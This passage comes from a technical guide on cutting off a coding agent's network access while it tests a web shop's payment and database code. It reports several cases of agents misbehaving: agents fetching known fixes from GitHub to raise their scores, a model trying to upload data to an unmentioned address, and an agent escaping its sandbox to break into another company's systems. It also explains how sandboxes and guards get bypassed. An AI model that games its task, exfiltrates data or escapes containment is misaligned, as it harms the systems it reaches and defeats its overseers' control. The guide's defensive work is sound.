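The developers also have to close any access they opened for one phase before starting the next. If the person running the integration test allows calls to the payment host and forgets to block them again, the agent will have access in its next session. Using a separate environment for each phase is safer than switching one environment's settings back and forth.

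### The shop's route table

With the rule settled, the developers can fill in a decision for every route they found. This is their table for the agent phase.

| Route | Where it leads in the shop | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` and the processes it starts | Whatever database `DATABASE_URL` names | Set it to the test database and block all other connections |
| Checkout code that the tests run | The payment service | Block it and use a stand-in |
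| Receipt code that the tests run | The email service, and through it real customers | Block it and use a stand-in |
| Database MCP server | The production database, over the server's own connection | Disconnect it, or connect it to the test database with a test password |
| Hook that runs the tests after each edit | The same places as the tests, but outside the sandbox | Remove it, or run the whole harness in a container |
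| Web fetch tool | Any public page, including the live shop | Allow a few documentation sites |
| Browser control | The payment dashboard, with the developer's login | Use a separate profile with no logins |
| Setup script | The package registry, plus a database migration | Keep the installation and run the migration on the test database |
| `localhost:5433` | The production database, through the tunnel | Close the tunnel before the session |
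| 10.0.4.12 | The production database, over the company network | Disconnect from that network and block private addresses |
| Docker's Unix socket | A new container with its own network access | Block it; a developer starts the test database |
| Push to the main branch | A job that updates the live site and its database | A developer reviews the code and pushes it |

Most of these decisions take a few minutes and add little work for the developers afterwards. Blocking the agent from pushing is an exception, because somebody then has to review and push every change. A busy team may prefer to let the agent push to a separate branch, in which case the table needs another row for the jobs that branch starts. If one of those jobs deploys a preview of the shop using the live payment key, the agent can reach production by pushing to that branch, even though it can't push to the main one.

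## Giving the agent something safe to call instead

The shop's rule blocks every outside service during the agent phase, but the agent still has to work on code that charges cards and sends email. Without substitutes for those services, the tests fail. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, warns that these failures tempt developers to loosen the network policy until no isolation is left. The shop's developers should therefore set up substitutes before turning on the block.

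They start with the refund function, because a live call from it moves real money:

```js
async function refundOrder(order, payments) {
  const result = await payments.refund({
    charge: order.chargeId,
    amount: order.totalCents,
  });
  return result.status === "succeeded" ? "refunded" : "needs review";
}
```

The second argument, `payments`, is the object that contacts the payment company. The live site passes in the real one, and a test can pass in a substitute.

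### Test doubles written by hand

A test double is a stand-in for a real component, used in tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) lists five kinds. A dummy is only a placeholder, and a stub returns answers fixed in advance. Spies and mocks also let the test check how the code called them. A fake is a simplified working version, such as a small in-memory database. Developers often call all of these mocks.

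This test for the refund function uses Jest, a common test runner for JavaScript:

```js
test("refunds the full amount once", async () => {
  const payments = {
    refund: jest.fn().mockResolvedValue({ status: "succeeded" }),
  };
  const order = { chargeId: "ch_1", totalCents: 5000 };

  expect(await refundOrder(order, payments)).toBe("refunded");
  expect(payments.refund.mock.calls).toEqual([
    [{ charge: "ch_1", amount: 5000 }],
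  ]);
});
```

`jest.fn()` creates a function that returns the chosen answer and records each call. The last check passes only if the code requested one refund of 5,000 cents.

The check on calls is easy to leave out, and some expensive bugs get through without it. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that may ask a bank up to three times to authorise a payment, but should retry only after a timeout. The test double times out on the first call and approves the second. A faulty version of the function ignores the approval and makes a third call. It still returns the right result, so only the check on the number of calls exposes the fault.

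Hand-written test doubles are fast, and they make rare events such as timeouts easy to test. They work well for testing the shop's own logic, but they are poor evidence of how the payment company's service behaves.

### Recorded responses

A recording is a real response that a tool saves to a file and replays in later tests. Suppose a customer asks for a refund they have already received. The agent guesses that the service will return a status of "failed" and writes a double that does so, and the refund function correctly returns "needs review". A developer then requests the repeat refund in the payment company's test mode, outside the agent's session, and saves the response, which is an HTTP error with the code `already_refunded`. The shop's payment library turns HTTP errors into exceptions, so the refund function crashes when the test replays the recording through that library. The agent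 can now fix the function offline.

A recording is reliable only for the case it captured. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds of substitute with real services in 110 test scenarios, and counted a success only if the substitute returned the right status codes, structure and values. Simple replay succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios. In one scenario, a demonstration payment service declines charges above $100, but replay approved a charge of $100.01 because nobody had recorded a decline. The test put recordings at a disadvantage, since it emphasised errors and edge cases missing from the recorded traffic, and for two of the three systems the recordings held no response bodies. But a more elaborate replay method that had real response bodies still reached only 7%. The shop should record the cases it cares about and not expect a replay tool to handle others correctly.

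Recordings also go out of date. A test that replays a response recorded in June will still pass in December even if the payment company has changed its API since then, so each file needs a date and someone has to re-record it from time to time.

Like any saved response, a recording can put customer data in the repository. It can also leak secrets, because a saved request often includes the header with the shop's payment key. The safest approach is to record only in test mode with invented customers, have the tool remove keys and cookies before it writes the file, and read the file before committing it. Some replay tools forward a request to the real service when they find no matching recording, so the developers should switch that off.

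### Mock servers, test modes, databases and simulators

A mock server answers HTTP requests in place of the real service. Tools such as Prism can generate one from an interface description, a file that lists a service's addresses, fields and data types. This takes little work and catches mistakes such as a missing field. But the description contains few business rules, and Zhang points out that a mock payment service built this way approves every well-formed request, regardless of the card or amount. The mock would also miss a mix-up between dollars and cents, because both amounts are valid numbers. The shop might use a mock server while writing a new payment library, before it has any recordings.

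A provider's test mode is the provider's own system running with pretend money. It often includes special card numbers that trigger a decline or another outcome. Test mode is usually the closest substitute for the live service, but every request still leaves the machine, and an outage at the provider can make the tests fail. It also depends on the shop using the test key rather than the live one, so the shop uses test mode only for checks that a person supervises.

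For the orders database, the agent can use a local PostgreSQL database instead of an imitation, because PostgreSQL is free and runs on a laptop. A developer starts an empty database, the project's migrations create the tables, and a script adds invented orders. If the version and settings match production, the local database will behave almost identically. SQLite, a lighter database, starts faster but follows different rules. For example, by default it will store a word in a column meant for whole numbers, which PostgreSQL rejects.

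Test suites routinely empty such a database, so a wrong address can cause the same kind of loss as on the Supabase site. According to Madden, Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database for the version of its structure, and a migration won't run unless the marker matches the expected version. That won't protect a production database with the same structure as the test copy, and it doesn't cover a test suite's own clean-up commands. The shop's developers can add a simple check by having their set-up script create a table called `disposable_test_database` and making the clean-up step stop if that table is missing.

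Some tools simulate a whole service, including the state it keeps between requests. Cloud platform emulators do this with handwritten code and may lack rarely used features. Newer research tools generate the behaviour instead. *MockMaster* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each call a test makes to an outside service, generates a range of possible responses and saves them for reuse. Zhang's simulator uses a language model to answer each request while the test runs.

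Zhang's simulator succeeded in 93% of scenarios when it had the real service's source code, but only 18% when it didn't. The lower figure is more relevant to the shop because payment companies rarely publish their source code. The simulator takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds per request. If it uses a hosted model, it also sends the shop's code and the test's requests to the model's provider, so the shop's rule would block the simulator during the agent phase.

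| Substitute | Fidelity | Upkeep | What it still sends over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written double | Depends on what its author knows about the service | Edit it when the service changes | Nothing |
| Recorded response | Exact for one case on one date | Record it again regularly and remove secrets | Nothing during replay, but making it needs a real request |
| Generated mock server | Right fields and types, few business rules | Generate it again when the description changes | Nothing outside the machine |
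| Provider's test mode | Usually the closest to the live service | Little, because the provider runs it | Every request |
| Disposable local database | Almost identical if the version and settings match | Keep the version and invented data current | Nothing outside the machine |
| Simulated service | Varies widely; a model does much better with the source code | Update the emulator, or the code given to the model | Nothing for a local emulator; code and requests for a hosted model |

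The shop needs only some of these. For the agent's daily work, hand-written doubles, a few recordings and the local database are enough.

### A guard inside the test runner

Tests can still reach a real service by accident. Say the agent adds a confirmation email to the refund function and forgets to write a double for the email service. The next test run may send a real message. A guard in the test runner makes that test fail instead. The shop's guard is a file that Jest loads before each test file, through its `setupFilesAfterEnv` setting:

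```js
const net = require("node:net");
let attempts = 0;

net.Socket.prototype.connect = function () {
  attempts += 1;
  throw new Error("Network blocked. Use the doubles in test/doubles.");
};

afterEach(() => {
  const seen = attempts;
  attempts = 0;
  expect(seen).toBe(0);
});
```

Node, the program that runs the shop's JavaScript, normally opens HTTP and database connections through this `connect` function. The guard replaces it with a version that counts the attempt and throws an error. If the refund function treats a failed email as unimportant, it will catch the error and carry on, and the test would pass if the check in `afterEach` didn't fail it. The error message points to the doubles and leaves out how to turn the guard off, because an agent may follow such a hint.

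This version also blocks the local test database. Tests that need the database can run as a separate group, with a guard that allows connections only to the database's port. Allowing everything on `localhost` would let tests reach production through the tunnel.

Python developers can use pytest-socket, a ready-made guard. Running `pytest --disable-socket` makes a test fail if it tries to use Python's socket interface, the standard way for Python code to open connections. The plugin can also allow chosen hosts (see its source file, *pytest_socket.py*). But psycopg, a popular PostgreSQL driver, connects through a C library instead of Python's socket interface, so the guard could stop a refund request over HTTP but miss a connection to the production database. The shop's guard has a similar gap, because it changes only the process that loads it. If a test starts `curl` or a Prisma command, that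 program can connect freely.

A guard of this kind can't contain an agent that can edit the test files. The agent may delete the guard without bad intent, for example when a developer asks it to fix a failing test and the guard caused the error. It can also run the shop's code directly, without the test runner. The developers can require a review of every change to the guard, but the review happens after the connection. Preventing the connection requires a block that the agent can't edit or bypass. The guard is still useful because it shows which test tried to connect.

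It also does nothing in a project without tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 GitHub projects that their creators describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool wrote the code from plain-language requests with little or no review. Only 52.8% had test files, and the share was 40.0% for JavaScript projects. The share is rising, and 72.2% of the projects created in October and November 2026 had tests.

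### How coding agents use mocks

Agents often write mocks, and more often than people do. Hora and Robbes analysed about 1.25 million commits made in 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. They identified agents from the author and co-author lines, and mocks from names containing words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The gap was smaller within the same repository. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% and 28%, and in those with fewer, the difference was negligible.

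The study counts mocks of a project's own code together with mocks of outside services, so its result may be less encouraging than it looks for a team that wants to avoid live calls. Replacing too much of the shop's own code would let tests pass while the shop was broken. But a blanket rule against mocks can cause live calls. Hora and Robbes found a project whose CLAUDE.md contains the instruction "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. An agent that followed this rule in the shop would send its test refunds to the real payment service. The shop's instructions should tell the agent to replace the payment and email services and to use real code for nearly everything else.

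Agents don't always write mocks that accurately imitate what they replace. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from 165 Java and Python test suites and asked six models and three coding agents to rewrite them. The agents worked without network access or the code behind the components they were imitating, much as the shop's agent would. Nearly every test suite the agents delivered passed, but in Python their stubs scored only about 49% for agreement with the reference versions, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing stubs. The six models averaged 68% without an agent harness. The choice of model does not fully explain the agents' lower score, because all three used DeepSeek, which scored 64% on its own. In Java, the agents did better, scoring 69% against the models' 62%. A stub can differ from the reference and still be reasonable, so these scores are not error rates, but they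 do show that a passing test is weak evidence that its stub is right.

Mocks can also go out of date. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests, or accepted code changes, in 391 Java repositories. After adjustment for the repository and the size of the change, pull requests involving an agent had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, but 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing ones. The paper didn't examine mocks separately, but this pattern could leave old ones in place. It also cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. An outdated mock can create this kind of test, because the test doesn't fail when the real service changes.

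### Contract tests

A contract test checks whether the real service still behaves as the double does. Pact and Spring Cloud Contract are two tools for this. The team that calls a service lists the requests it depends on and the response it expects to each. Its tests use doubles that follow this list, and the team that runs the service checks the real code against it. If someone renames a field that the callers need, the check fails, ideally before release.

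The payment company is unlikely to run a small shop's list, so the developers have to run it themselves in test mode. They run it once a week and before any release that changes payments, in a job that has a test key and is allowed to reach the payment company. The job runs outside the agent's session, and the agent can't see the key or change the job.

For refunds, the job creates a pretend charge of $50 and calls `refundOrder` with the real payment library. It then looks up the refund and checks that the company recorded $50.00. This catches a mix-up between dollars and cents even if the agent made the same mistake in its double. The job requests the same refund again and compares the error with the recording.

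Suppose one week the job finds that refunds now start with the status "pending" and change to "succeeded" a few minutes later. The refund function would label them all "needs review", even though all the offline tests pass. A developer removes the account details from the new response and gives it to the agent, which updates the double, the recording and the function without contacting the payment company.

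Contract tests cover only the requests and responses that somebody listed, and even the provider's test mode can differ from the live service. In test mode, for example, a refund may finish immediately, while a real one takes the bank days to process. After a change to the payment code, a developer should still check the first few real refunds.

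## Cutting the network in the operating system

The guard in the shop's test runner can't stop other programs from connecting. But every program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a connection, so a block there works whatever language the program is written in.

Suppose `DATABASE_URL` still holds the production database's address, 10.0.4.12, and the agent runs `npm test` on a Linux laptop. The connection takes five steps:

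1. The database driver asks the kernel for a socket, the object a program uses to send and receive data.
2. The driver asks the kernel to connect the socket to 10.0.4.12 on port 5432.
3. The kernel looks for a route, meaning a network device that leads towards that address.
4. The kernel checks the outgoing packet against its firewall rules.
5. The packet leaves through the network card. In a virtual machine the card is simulated, and the host machine controls it.

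Each mechanism below breaks this chain at some point, and the processes that a command starts inherit the limit, except in some cases with an account-based firewall rule.

### Network namespaces and bubblewrap

A network namespace is a separate set of network devices, routes and firewall rules within one Linux kernel. A new namespace has only a loopback device, which carries traffic within that namespace, so the kernel finds no route to 10.0.4.12 and the driver gets the error "Network is unreachable". Boelen shows the same message for a blocked `ping`.

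Claude Code and Codex both create namespaces on Linux with a small program called bubblewrap. A developer can also run it directly:

```sh
bwrap --unshare-pid --unshare-net --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --tmpfs /run --tmpfs /tmp --bind "$PWD" "$PWD" npm test
```

`--unshare-net` cuts the network. Most of the other options make the disk read-only outside the project and hide `/run` and `/tmp`, where many programs, including Docker, keep their Unix sockets. Hiding them matters because a process in an empty network namespace can still use Unix sockets in the file system, according to *systemd.exec(5)*, a manual page for systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines. Name lookups can also get out this way. In *F21 System Wide Change*, a Fedora mailing-list discussion, one developer recommends a lookup helper because services without a network can still query it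 through its socket.

McVittie (2024) explains in *Linux*, a thread on a security mailing list, that Bubblewrap sets up a working `localhost` before it drops its privileges and starts the command. Tests can therefore start a server and connect to it. But this `localhost` belongs to the namespace, not the laptop, so tests can't reach the shop's tunnel on port 5433 or a test database running on the laptop. If the tests need a database, the test script can start PostgreSQL inside the sandbox.

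To rejoin the laptop's network, a command would need administrator rights on the laptop itself. Root access inside the sandbox isn't enough.

### System-call filters and Seatbelt

Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel. A filter that blocks the creation of internet sockets stops the tests before they can connect, and the driver gets the error "Operation not permitted".

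A seccomp filter can check only the numbers passed with a system call. In a `connect` call, the destination address is stored elsewhere in the program's memory, so the filter can't allow 127.0.0.1 while blocking 10.0.4.12. The filter also has to block `io_uring`, a newer interface that can open sockets without the usual system calls. A process can't remove its own filter, even as root, but it may still be able to get a program outside the sandbox to connect for it.

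*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes an earlier Linux version of Codex that relied on seccomp to block the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default. The seccomp filter can also block the Unix sockets that bubblewrap's network namespace leaves open.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the system. A text file called a profile lists what a process may do. This one blocks every connection except to a test database on the same laptop:

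```scheme
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:5432"))
```

The command `sandbox-exec -f no-network.sb npm test` runs the tests under the profile saved as `no-network.sb`. Connecting to 10.0.4.12 then fails with "Operation not permitted". Connecting to the tunnel fails with the same error because the exception covers only port 5432. Root access doesn't remove the profile.

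This short profile restricts nothing else, so a command may still be able to have the desktop open a web page in the browser, which runs outside the sandbox. A stricter profile would start by denying everything, but such profiles are hard to write. Willison (2025) calls `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented", and Apple marks the command as deprecated. Most developers should use the profile their harness generates.

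### Firewall rules for the agent's account

A firewall can also block traffic according to the user account that sent it. On Linux, an administrator can create an account called `agent`, run the agent's commands under it and load these rules into nftables, the kernel's firewall:

```
table inet agent_egress {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    meta skuid "agent" oifname "lo" tcp dport 5432 accept
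    meta skuid "agent" reject
  }
}
```

The account can reach only the test database on the laptop. The firewall rejects the tests' packet to 10.0.4.12, and the driver reports "Connection refused". That message can mislead an agent into thinking the database is down. Replacing `reject` with `drop` is usually worse, because the tests then wait until the connection times out.

The wording of such a rule needs care. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a hands-on guide from November 2026, tried the reverse rule, which accepts traffic from every user except the agent. That rule refused the last packets of every other user's connections, probably because the kernel no longer linked those packets to an account once the program had closed its socket.

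Changing the rules takes root access, but a command can get around them by running something as another user, so the `agent` account must have no `sudo` rights and no access to Docker's socket. A name lookup can also get past the rules if a system service sends the query under its own account.

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why Codex uses this method on Windows. The first prototype needed no administrator rights. It set the usual proxy variables to a dead address, so that tools using them would fail to connect, and put fake `ssh` and `scp` commands ahead of the real ones. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but any program could ignore the variables and open a socket itself. PostgreSQL drivers generally ignore them, so the shop's tests would have reached production.

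Windows Firewall could have blocked the sandboxed commands' traffic, but only by blocking other programs too. A rule for `python.exe` would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for the developer's account would have blocked everything the developer ran. Codex now creates two extra accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them, `CodexSandboxOffline`. Setup requires administrator rights.

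### Containers and virtual machines

A Docker container has its own network namespace, but Docker normally connects it to the internet. `docker run --network none` leaves the container with only loopback, and the shop's tests get "Network is unreachable", as they do with bubblewrap. Processes in the container can't undo this unless they can access Docker's socket, have the powers `--privileged` grants, or can exploit a kernel flaw.

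InsiderLLM describes a case where such a block worked. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, when asked to write a security rule, had tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address that nobody had mentioned. The upload failed because the container had no route out. Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000 and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate or an accident of training. Another project without such a block logged 11 fetches from similar invented addresses. One request carried a fragment of a working file.

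All containers on a machine share its kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a hostile program has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine before it can attack the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) calls container isolation weaker for this reason but does not settle how Seatbelt compares. Several agent sandboxes use a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent inside one, and *Docker Sandboxes Kits* (Bisi, 2026) adapts that sandbox for another coding agent.

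A virtual machine doesn't cut the network by itself. ccvm, a tool for running Claude Code in a virtual machine, leaves outgoing traffic open until the user lists the permitted hosts, then installs firewall rules inside the virtual machine as root (*Egress control*). An agent that gained root there could presumably remove the rules. Giving the virtual machine no network card, or blocking its traffic on the host, avoids this problem. Without a card, the tests get the error "Network is unreachable", and only someone with control of the host can add one.

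### Installing with a network, working without one

If the network is off from the start, `npm` can't download the shop's packages. Codex's cloud version solves this with its separate setup phase, an arrangement that Willison (2025) noted when OpenAI launched it in May 2025. The shop's developers can do the same on a laptop with Docker:

```sh
docker network create --internal shop-test
docker run -d --name testdb --network shop-test \
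  -e POSTGRES_PASSWORD=test postgres:18
docker run --rm -v "$PWD":/work -w /work node:24 npm ci
docker run --rm --network shop-test -v "$PWD":/work -w /work \
  -e DATABASE_URL=postgres://postgres:test@testdb/postgres \
  node:24 npm test
```

The first command creates a network with no route to the outside, and the second starts a test database on it. The third installs the packages in a temporary container with internet access. The last runs the tests on the isolated network, where they can reach `testdb` but not 10.0.4.12. The tests may be able to reach programs on the laptop that accept connections on all its addresses, so the developers should still close the tunnel.

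Using a new container for each phase also stops any program that setup left running. Such a program might otherwise not be covered by the later block and could give the agent a way to reach the network. The packages are a risk too, because `npm` can run their scripts during installation, while the network is on.

The agent can also add an install script to `package.json`, and that script will run with network access the next time somebody installs the packages. The developer who reads the setup script should therefore check `package.json` too.

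Some tools download extra parts when they first run, so developers should run the tests once without a network before they start the agent. If the agent needs a new package later, it has to ask a developer, who checks the package's name and runs setup again. This is slower, but it gives the developer a chance to notice a package that the model has made up.

### Keeping the harness outside

If the harness and its commands run in one container, `--network none` also cuts the harness off from its model. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The harness (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the Mac as usual and sends each command to a small server on the same machine, which runs the command in a Linux virtual machine and returns the output.

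When the shop's agent runs `npm test` this way, the tests run in the virtual machine, which has no outside connection by default. They can read and write only the folders the developer has shared. Willison chose this design over running the agent inside the sandbox because it prevents the agent from modifying its own program or surroundings and makes the boundary easier to audit.

Of the three prototypes, one emulates a PC inside Node and needs no other software, one uses Apple's container tool, and one uses QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. All three accept commands in the same format, so a developer can switch between them without changing the agent.

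The pattern works only if the harness has no other way to run commands. Willison's example starts Pi with `--no-builtin-tools`, because its ordinary shell tool would run commands directly on the Mac. Hooks and MCP servers that the harness starts may also run outside the sandbox. The shared folder is another weak point. The agent can change what `npm test` does, and if a developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, the new code will have full network access.

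### When the block is off and nobody notices

Claude Code's sandbox, which by default gives only a warning when it can't start, may fail because bubblewrap isn't installed or because Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's documentation gives a security profile that fixes the Ubuntu problem. These settings make Claude Code stop instead of continuing without protection:

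```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last line stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Commands listed under `excludedCommands` still run outside it, so that list should be empty or very short.

Codex had a similar problem on Ubuntu, but it was easier to notice because the commands didn't run. A change note in *core-agent-ide/codex-rs/linux-sandbox/README.md* describes systems where the copy of bubblewrap supplied with Codex failed with errors such as "setting up uid map: Permission denied". A frustrated developer may then turn the sandbox off.

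Many Docker containers don't allow bubblewrap to create namespaces. Claude Code has a setting for this, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens security and is suitable only where something else enforces isolation. For Codex, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and then running Codex with its own sandbox off. A developer who turns off the sandbox without configuring the container has no network block. A developer can check the container by running `curl https://example.com` in an ordinary shell inside it, outside the harness. If the request succeeds, the container isn't blocking network access. Developers should also search their settings files for `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, in case someone copied it from a container to a laptop.

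The most deceptive failure in InsiderLLM's guide involved systemd user units, services that a developer can set up without administrator rights. They accepted settings that were supposed to cut the network, then let everything through. Poettering (2022), who co-created systemd, had explained part of the reason in *Using IPAddressAllow/IPAddressDeny on --user scopes*. The kernel reserves the mechanism behind `IPAddressDeny`, which blocks addresses, for privileged processes. Most of systemd's sandbox settings "degrade gracefully" when they can't take effect, so the service starts without them. Poettering wrote that the project valued service files that work on every machine more than the sandbox settings.

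For `PrivateNetwork`, which is supposed to create an empty network namespace, this command shows what really happens:

```sh
systemd-run --user --pipe -p PrivateNetwork=yes cat /proc/net/dev
```

`/proc/net/dev` lists the network devices that the process can use. If it lists any device other than loopback (`lo`), the setting has failed. Querying systemd for the setting's value is not a useful test, because systemd returns the value the developer requested even if it didn't take effect. With Codex, `codex sandbox linux cat /proc/net/dev` does the same check.

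`IPAddressDeny` leaves the network devices in place, so the only real way to test the block is to attempt a connection. Even when the block works as designed, it can leave a gap. ctrl.blog's *systemd application firewalls by example* gives a configuration that blocks every address except `localhost` and points out that every other local service stays reachable. In the shop, that would include the tunnel to production.

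The main problem is with user units. According to ArchWiki, system units that run under a chosen account don't have the same limitation, but an administrator has to install them. The manual still warns against relying on `PrivateNetwork` alone.

A fallback can also be safe. The first version of agent-sandbox, an open-source wrapper for coding agents, was supposed to filter traffic according to the user's configuration. By default, it silently cut off all network access instead, so commands couldn't reach production.

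### Choosing a mechanism

*Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026) argues that a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a local coding agent, but that tests of an agent's hacking ability need several layers and constant monitoring. Prasakis cites a case that supports the second point, in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox, reach the internet and break into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

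Convenience also matters, because developers tend to avoid a sandbox that gets in their way. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Most respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university circles, so the figure is only a rough indication.

The shop's most likely problem is a test that calls the wrong address, and any of these mechanisms would block that call. The best fit is probably to run the whole harness in a container on the same internal network as the test database, because the container also covers the hook that runs after each edit. The harness will need one outside connection, to its model, through an egress proxy.

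| Mechanism | Threat it suits | Platform | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness's own sandbox | Mistakes and overeager shell commands | Linux and macOS; Codex also on Windows | Low: check the settings and test it |
| Bubblewrap or Seatbelt run by hand | The same, for one script or MCP server | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS | Low for one command, high for a detailed profile |
| Firewall rule for a separate account | Anything that runs under that account, including hooks | Linux and Windows | Medium: needs administrator rights and file permissions |
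| Container on an internal network | Mistakes, forgotten hooks and local MCP servers, if the harness runs inside | Linux; macOS and Windows through Docker Desktop | Medium: needs an exit for the model |
| External sandbox | Commands from a cheaper or less trusted model | Demonstrated on macOS | Medium: the tools are still prototypes |
| Virtual machine with its network blocked on the host | Hostile code that may attack the kernel | Linux, macOS and Windows | Medium with a ready-made product, high otherwise |

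## Letting through only listed hosts

The shop can't cut off network access completely, because the harness must reach its model, setup must reach npm's registry and GitHub, and the fetch tool must reach a few documentation sites. An egress proxy can allow these connections and refuse all others. The container joins a network whose only exit is the proxy, so direct connections to outside hosts fail.

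Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Avalon-M1* while training a model to work in teams of agents. They turned the network off where they could, but some tasks needed packages or pre-trained models, and setup had to copy code from GitHub. In one group of tasks, the agents had to fix bugs that people had already fixed in public. The researchers removed the fixes from the local code, but a later audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the original repository or the fix itself from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest. This cheating harmed no customers, but a team that allows GitHub for one download has the same problem, because its agent can also reach everything else there. The researchers then used a proxy whose rules can cover single paths as well as whole hosts.

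### One request through the proxy

Suppose a developer runs `npm ci` in the container during setup, and the container's settings give the proxy's address. npm downloads a package over HTTPS in these steps:

1. npm connects to the proxy and sends `CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443`, which asks for a connection to that host on the usual HTTPS port.
2. The proxy compares the name with its rules. If a rule denies the host, or no rule allows it, the proxy returns the error "403 Forbidden".
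3. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the host's numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names.
4. If the address is private, such as 10.0.4.12, the proxy refuses the connection.
5. Otherwise, the proxy connects to the registry and tells npm to go ahead. npm and the registry set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.

The address check matters when an allowed name resolves to a private address. Suppose the developers allow `*.shop.example` so that the agent can read the shop's public help pages, and an internal page for managing orders is at `admin.shop.example`. The name matches the allowed pattern, so only the address check stops the agent from opening the page. Codex's proxy makes this check and also refuses a host if the lookup fails or times out. In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described an experimental version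 of Docker Sandboxes that skipped the check for hosts the user had explicitly allowed.

OpenAI calls Codex's check "best-effort" because a hostname can resolve to a public address when the proxy checks it and a private one when the connection opens, which is known as DNS rebinding. To rule this out, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked. OpenAI advises anyone worried about hostile DNS to add a block at a lower level too. The shop has already done this by disconnecting the laptop from the company network, which makes 10.0.4.12 unreachable even if the proxy allows the connection.

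PostgreSQL drivers don't normally send `CONNECT` requests, so a database connection fails unless something else allows it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for automated workflows that drops all non-web traffic, including SSH and database connections. Docker Sandboxes can let such traffic through if a rule gives the destination's address and port. Codex's proxy supports SOCKS5 by default, which can carry other protocols, so non-web traffic may also pass through it.

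### How the lists match names

Most proxies of this kind use default deny, which means they refuse every host that no rule allows. But the same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. The table, based on Docker's *Policy concepts* and GitHub's *Network Permissions*, gives the rules for Codex, Docker Sandboxes (as of October 2026) and GitHub's workflow firewall.

| Entry | Codex | Docker Sandboxes | GitHub's workflow firewall |
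|---|---|---|---|
| `payments.example` | That host only | That host only | That host and all its subdomains |
| `*.payments.example` | Subdomains only | Subdomains one level down | All subdomains and the host itself |
| `**.payments.example` | The host and its subdomains | Subdomains at any depth | Not valid |

In GitHub's firewall, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, which it doesn't in Codex. A developer who copies `payments.example` from a Codex configuration into GitHub's firewall therefore also allows requests to `api.payments.example`, the host that handles refunds. An entry can also match too few hosts. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows `*.github.com` but has no entry for `github.com`. Under Codex's matching rules, this would permit requests to `api.github.com` and refuse an ordinary `git clone` from `github.com`.

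When one rule allows a host and another denies it, all three products deny it. The March version of Docker Sandboxes used the most specific rule instead, so a narrow allow could override a broad deny. Under the same policy, the current version would block that narrow exception. Zarov and colleagues' proxy applies its rules in order, so a deny has to come before any broader allow.

Writing a list from scratch takes some trial and error, so vendors supply ready-made ones. The recommended list for Copilot's cloud agent covers package and container registries, certificate authorities and hosts that supply web browsers for testing. A developer who turns on internet access in Codex's cloud version can choose a preset called "Common dependencies". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists all its entries, which include very broad names such as `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. A company that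 runs production systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud should look closely at `azure.com`, because Azure's management interface is at `management.azure.com`. If the entry covers subdomains, a command with the right credential could delete a production server.

The products also differ in whether they let an agent reach its own model by default. According to GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide*, turning off all outside access in a GitHub workflow still leaves the connection to the model open. Docker's strictest preset, "Locked Down", blocks the model's service until the developer allows it, and Docker's *Local policy* gives `api.anthropic.com` as an example. With its default policy, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, OpenShell, works with Claude Code but blocks Codex's calls to OpenAI. Developers can easily mistake these blocked calls for an outage.

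OpenAI (2026) has published a sample of the policy it uses for its own staff. It allows `*.openai.com` and Microsoft's login service, denies the text-sharing site `pastebin.com` and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. It also sets `allow_local_binding = true`, which lets commands reach local services and, according to Codex's documentation, local and private addresses in general. If a developer at the web shop copied that line while the tunnel to production was open on `localhost:5433`, the agent could reach the orders database.

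### Inspecting encrypted requests

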